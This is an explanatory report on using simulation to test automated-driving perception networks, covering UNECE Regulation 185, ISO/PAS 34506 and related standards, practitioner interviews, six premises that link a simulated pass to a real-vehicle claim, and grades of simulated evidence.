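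Both sets of rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global regulation required manufacturers to document their simulator's limitations, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of realism and specified only that quality should be in proportion to the risk. London, who works for the simulator vendor rFpro, suspects that there is no accuracy threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends so heavily on how each user configures it.

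There is no threshold for invariance either. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. For cameras, this fits the approach of Hu and colleagues, who used human performance to decide which image changes a network must tolerate. But the benchmark gives little guidance on how many missing lidar returns a detector must tolerate and still find a pedestrian.

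One provision of Regulation 185 could allow simulation to count for too much. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, under which assessors check "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars", meaning virtual, track and real-world tests. Foretellix, which sells testing software, takes this to mean that evidence from one pillar can fill a gap in another. If so, a manufacturer with no real recordings in fog could use simulated fog instead, without having measured how far it differs from real fog.

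Authorities could resist this by requiring demonstrations, audits or further tests, which the law firm Sidley notes the draft regulation would allow. However, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed explanation of the draft would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests virtually, provided that the tests stay within the simulator's scope and capability. Rerunning the same simulator can show that a simulated pass is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

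The details are still changing. A guidance document may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and the European Commission listed testing provisions that need more work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

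### Standards for simulators and for machine learning

On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. It covers replayed recordings, in which the vehicle's actions do not affect the simulated world, and simulations that respond to those actions. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme examines how the environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. Qualification can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

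The scope of ISO/PAS 34506 excludes the validation of individual models, such as sensor models. This is a serious omission for an invariance test, because a virtual test environment may reproduce traffic, roads and vehicle motion well enough to qualify even if its lidar model returns the same points from black cotton as from white. A manufacturer therefore has to validate the sensor model separately. A draft standard, ISO 11010-2, would classify sensor models, which would help buyers compare them, but a model's class is not evidence that it simulates a particular coat accurately.

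A policy lead at Wayve, which contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, told Highways News that the company hopes the standard will develop to cover the latest simulation methods. This suggests the standard does not yet fully cover simulators based on generative models, such as Wayve's.

Other standards and guidance deal with the safety argument or the data:

- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing someone in low sun. It calls the circumstances that set off such a hazard triggering conditions, and aims to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios that nobody knows about. A simulator can test only those triggering conditions that its developers have modelled, so it is better at exploring known hazards than at discovering unknown ones.
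- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats the management of data sets as part of safety. A synthetic test set therefore needs a stated purpose and a check that it suits that purpose, just as a real one does.
- **UL 4600** requires a safety case for an autonomous product but leaves the developer to choose and justify the tests and pass marks.
- **AMLAS**, a method from the University of York, builds a safety argument for a machine-learning component in stages. It requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Synthetic data is usually strong on accuracy, because the simulator knows where every object is, and on balance, because the tester can render as many rare cases as needed. Its weak point is relevance, meaning how well the data matches the conditions in which the network will operate.

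### A safety case that stays inside the simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2023) uses AMLAS to build a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency braking system. SMIRK uses radar to detect an object ahead and a neural network to check from camera images whether it is a pedestrian. Another network rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The system runs only in a commercial simulator, in a deliberately small operational design domain, and the safety case does not cover real cars.

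That restriction removes the transfer problem, because simulated tests are direct evidence of how SMIRK behaves in the simulator. The safety case is a useful worked example of how to link requirements, data and test results, and Borg and colleagues released it openly, so other researchers can inspect and reuse it. But someone who copied its structure for a production car would still need to argue that the simulated results apply to real sensor data.

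### What test engineers report

Interviews with practitioners suggest that companies often lack such an argument. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports on interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners judged a simulator by what they needed it for. One that is good enough for testing route planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. They considered perception particularly hard to test because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce.

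They also described how a network can behave differently in the vehicle than on the development computer, because engineers usually shrink and convert it before installing it, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Engineers then repeat the simulated tests, which is sensible, but the tests have to include the inputs where a small change matters, such as a barely visible pedestrian.

None of the practitioners had a generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough or to argue that a learned system is safe. One used goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that links each safety claim to its evidence, but still found the top-level claim hard to settle. Two said it was hard to justify a simulation's realism in a safety argument for a learning-based system.

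Seven of the nine interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers or their partners, and Song and colleagues did not inspect the companies' test records. The interviews therefore show that these problems exist in industry, but not how common they are.

### From a pass to a claim about the vehicle

A safety case should state exactly which claim a simulated pass is meant to support. A suitable claim is that, under the stated conditions, changing the tested factor makes the deployed network exceed its tolerance in less than a given share of real scenes. Inferring this from a simulated pass requires six premises.

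1. **The simulator models the factor.** It has to reproduce the physical effect through which the factor reaches the sensor. The manufacturer can support this by measuring the effect on the real signal, such as the number of lidar returns from a grey coat and from a black one, and comparing it with the simulated effect. The premise fails if the simulated data stays the same when the real data would change.

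2. **Only that factor changes.** To support this, the manufacturer can compare the two virtual scenes item by item, then check the rendered images for differences away from the altered object. With a generative model, a control edit that is supposed to change nothing should leave the detections as they were. Finding that every white coat in the library belongs to a taller pedestrian would defeat the premise.

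3. **The gap stays small in the altered condition.** Since a constant gap cancels, what matters is how much the gap between real and simulated results moves when the factor changes. Only real recordings in the altered condition, each with a simulated copy, can show this. A gap that moves by more than the safety margin defeats the premise, however well the two versions match in clear weather.

4. **The network relies on the same evidence in both versions.** The manufacturer can compare maps of the decisive pixels. A simpler check is to cover part of the scene, such as the stripes of the crossing, in the real and simulated images. If the network then loses the pedestrian in only one of them, it was relying on different evidence. If it loses neither, that is mild support, because it may rely on something that nobody covered.

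5. **The tests cover the operational design domain.** Weather records and logs from vehicles can show which conditions occur and in which combinations. A condition that appears in the logs but lies outside the tested range defeats the premise. So does a cluster of violations at the edge of the range, because the next step beyond it may be worse.

6. **The software and sensor match those in the vehicle.** The manufacturer can feed the same stored inputs to the tested network and to the vehicle's own computer, then compare the outputs. For the sensor, it needs matching hardware, firmware and settings. A lidar update that changes which echo the sensor reports would defeat the premise even if the network stayed the same.

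The third premise matters most. If the manufacturer measures a small, stable gap on a large random sample of real scenes, the result already includes any effects that the simulator leaves out and any difference in the evidence used. The first, second and fourth premises then matter mainly for scenes outside the sample, because they give a reason to expect a small gap there too, which the sample alone cannot. A manufacturer with few real recordings relies on them more.

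If each of the six premises has a 5% chance of being false, the probability that all six are true could be as low as 70%. A safety case that rates every step "highly likely" can therefore have a fairly weak conclusion.

Even if all six premises hold, the claim covers only stability, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the network detects pedestrians.

### A patterned coat by day and a lidar in heavy snow

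Two examples show how differently the argument can turn out. In the first, a manufacturer claims that changing the printed pattern on a pedestrian's coat does not cause the camera network to miss that pedestrian within 40 m on a dry, bright day. In the second, it claims that the share of pedestrians a lidar detector finds drops by at most 10 percentage points in heavy snow. The second claim allows some loss because snow can hide people from the sensor.

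| Premise | Coat pattern, camera, daylight | Heavy snow, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Factor modelled | Mostly. Fine patterns need care | Partly. Falling flakes are easier to model than snow on the ground or the sensor |
| Only that factor changes | Easy to arrange | Unrealistic, since snow changes the whole scene |
| Small gap in the altered condition | Can be measured from a parked car | Needs recordings from many snowfalls |
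| Same evidence used | Can be checked on the pedestrian | Hard to check, because the points themselves change |
| Domain covered | Depends on the choice of coats and bodies | "Heavy snow" covers very different conditions |
| Same software and sensor | Can be checked | Can be checked, but results may apply to one lidar model only |

The coat claim does not depend on most of the effects that simulators handle badly. Sensor noise matters little in daylight, and ordinary cloth is not retroreflective. The main risk is that the simulator renders a fine pattern wrongly. The manufacturer can test for this by photographing a few fabrics at several distances and comparing the photos with renderings of the same fabrics.

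The claim should cover only the printed pattern, because that is all the test changes. A claim about clothing would also have to cover folds, outlines, hoods and shiny materials. A claim that included night would have to account for reflective clothing, which kept two of three production cars from braking in some of the IIHS tests.

The third premise is also practical to test for coats, because a crew can record a mannequin from a parked car, as described earlier. If 300 randomly chosen pairs produce no violation, the real violation rate for that population of scenes is probably below 1%. The mannequin has to look like a person in the camera data, and the coats have to come from a wider range than the simulator's library. The SIMPLER simulator closely matched reality on patterned tables, which is mildly encouraging, but that result was for robot arms.

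Even the first premise of the snow claim is doubtful. The model by Hahner and colleagues leaves out lying snow, and Linnhoff and colleagues found in airfield measurements that snowfall rate alone does not predict the number of false points. A tester who sets the simulator to match a day with few false points could pass a network that would fail on another day with the same snowfall rate.

Flakes, temperature and wind vary from storm to storm, so 200 recordings from one storm are closer to one sample of heavy snow than to 200. To support the third premise, the manufacturer could leave a lidar facing a mannequin all winter and compare detection in each snowfall with detection in the clear weather before it. It would then have to simulate those snowfalls from measured flake sizes and check, for each storm, whether detection drops as much in simulation as in the recordings. It would need new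 recordings for a different lidar.

A manufacturer that cannot do this could exclude heavy snow from the operational design domain. It would then have to show that the vehicle recognises heavy snow in time and stops safely. If recognition depends on how the lidar data looks in snow, the same doubts about the simulator apply. A weather sensor or a conservative forecast might be easier to validate.

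### Three grades of evidence

A simple way to find out how much a safety case relies on a simulated pass is to remove the simulated results and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim.

| Use of the simulation | If the simulated results are deleted | What the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | The claim is unaffected | A working test and a way to check failures on real data |
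| Supporting evidence | The claim still stands, but with a wider margin or for fewer conditions | Evidence for all six premises, including real pairs in each altered condition |
| Main evidence | The claim falls | The same, plus a numerical limit on the real violation rate that holds for the deployed network across the stated conditions |

For fault finding, the simulator only has to produce leads for engineers to investigate. A false alarm wastes some of their time. Passes add nothing to the safety case at this grade, no matter how many there are. Fault finding suits generative weather, extreme domain randomization and other methods that produce revealing images without a reliable link to reality.

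Simulation can support a safety case when real tests establish the claim for a limited set of scenes and the simulator helps extend it to more. For example, real pairs might cover 20 coats at five locations, and simulated tests might cover 500 coats at 1,000 locations. If the two agree where they overlap, a pass in simulation makes it less likely that the real pairs happened to miss a common problem.

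A simulated pass must meet a much higher standard to serve as the main evidence, especially for rare violations. To show with real tests alone that a violation occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 scenes, a tester needs about 3,000 pairs with no violation. For simulation to cut that number to a tenth, the paired estimator needs a correlation of roughly 0.95 between real and simulated changes. The correlation is likely to be much lower for rare violations, and a few hundred pairs may be too few to measure it.

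Simulated tests of heavy snow on a lidar can therefore only be used to find faults, at least with the published models. A coat-pattern test also starts at that grade, but it could become supporting evidence once the manufacturer has a few hundred matched pairs. It could become main evidence for a modest violation rate in a narrow domain, though no published experiment on driving has reached that point. SMIRK's simulated results are main evidence only for a claim about a simulated car.

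A grade applies only to one combination of factor, network, sensor and simulator. A manufacturer cannot use a good result on the coat test to raise the grade of the snow test. After a software update, either test may be usable only for fault finding until someone repeats the comparison.

### Should simulation carry more of the weight?

People who want to rely more on simulation can point to rare and dangerous conditions. Testers can't ask a child to run out between parked cars at dusk, and they could wait months for low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in a dark coat to coincide. Two of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed favoured moving suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes hazardous.

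Rare conditions have the fewest real recordings, so the gap between simulated and real results is least known where simulation would be most useful. Danger need not prevent real recording, because a test of perception doesn't require a moving car or a real child. For rare weather, the manufacturer can measure the gap at several milder levels. If the gap grows from light fog to moderate fog, the simulated result for dense fog deserves little trust. If it stays the same, the dense-fog result has some support, although a new effect could still appear in denser fog.

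Repeatability is another advantage of simulation. A simulator can isolate the effect of a coat from the variation between runs on a test track, and it can put every new software version through the same scenes. But a biased simulator gives the same wrong answer every time, so running it more often only makes that answer look more certain. Variation between runs is also part of the risk. If a network detects a pedestrian in four runs out of five, a single simulated run with fixed sensor noise will probably miss the problem. This is a good reason to apply both parts of the EU principle on random models, by repeating a run exactly to trace a fault and by varying the noise to estimate how often it occurs.

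The manufacturer usually chooses the simulator, the scenes and the tolerance, so it could adjust all three until the network passes. Storing each version helps because an auditor can then see what changed. Fixing the pass mark before the tests begin, as one of the interviewed practitioners recommended, also helps. The strongest protection is a set of pairs of real recordings that the manufacturer has not seen. An authority could record a few dozen pairs, ask the manufacturer to predict the results in simulation, and then compare the predictions with the real results. The EU principles already allow authorities to carry out physical tests when they assess a simulation.

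Defenders of simulation can also point out that real tests are imperfect. Track tests use mannequins instead of people and fog chambers instead of foggy motorways, and the track has no parked vans or confusing shop windows. Their results therefore also need an argument that they transfer to the road. EU law recognises this in part by requiring substitute targets to have the characteristics that matter to the sensors. But a track test uses the real lens, detector and light, so it has fewer steps that could fail. A safety case should check both kinds of test against the same six premises, and the track test will usually need less extra evidence to support them.
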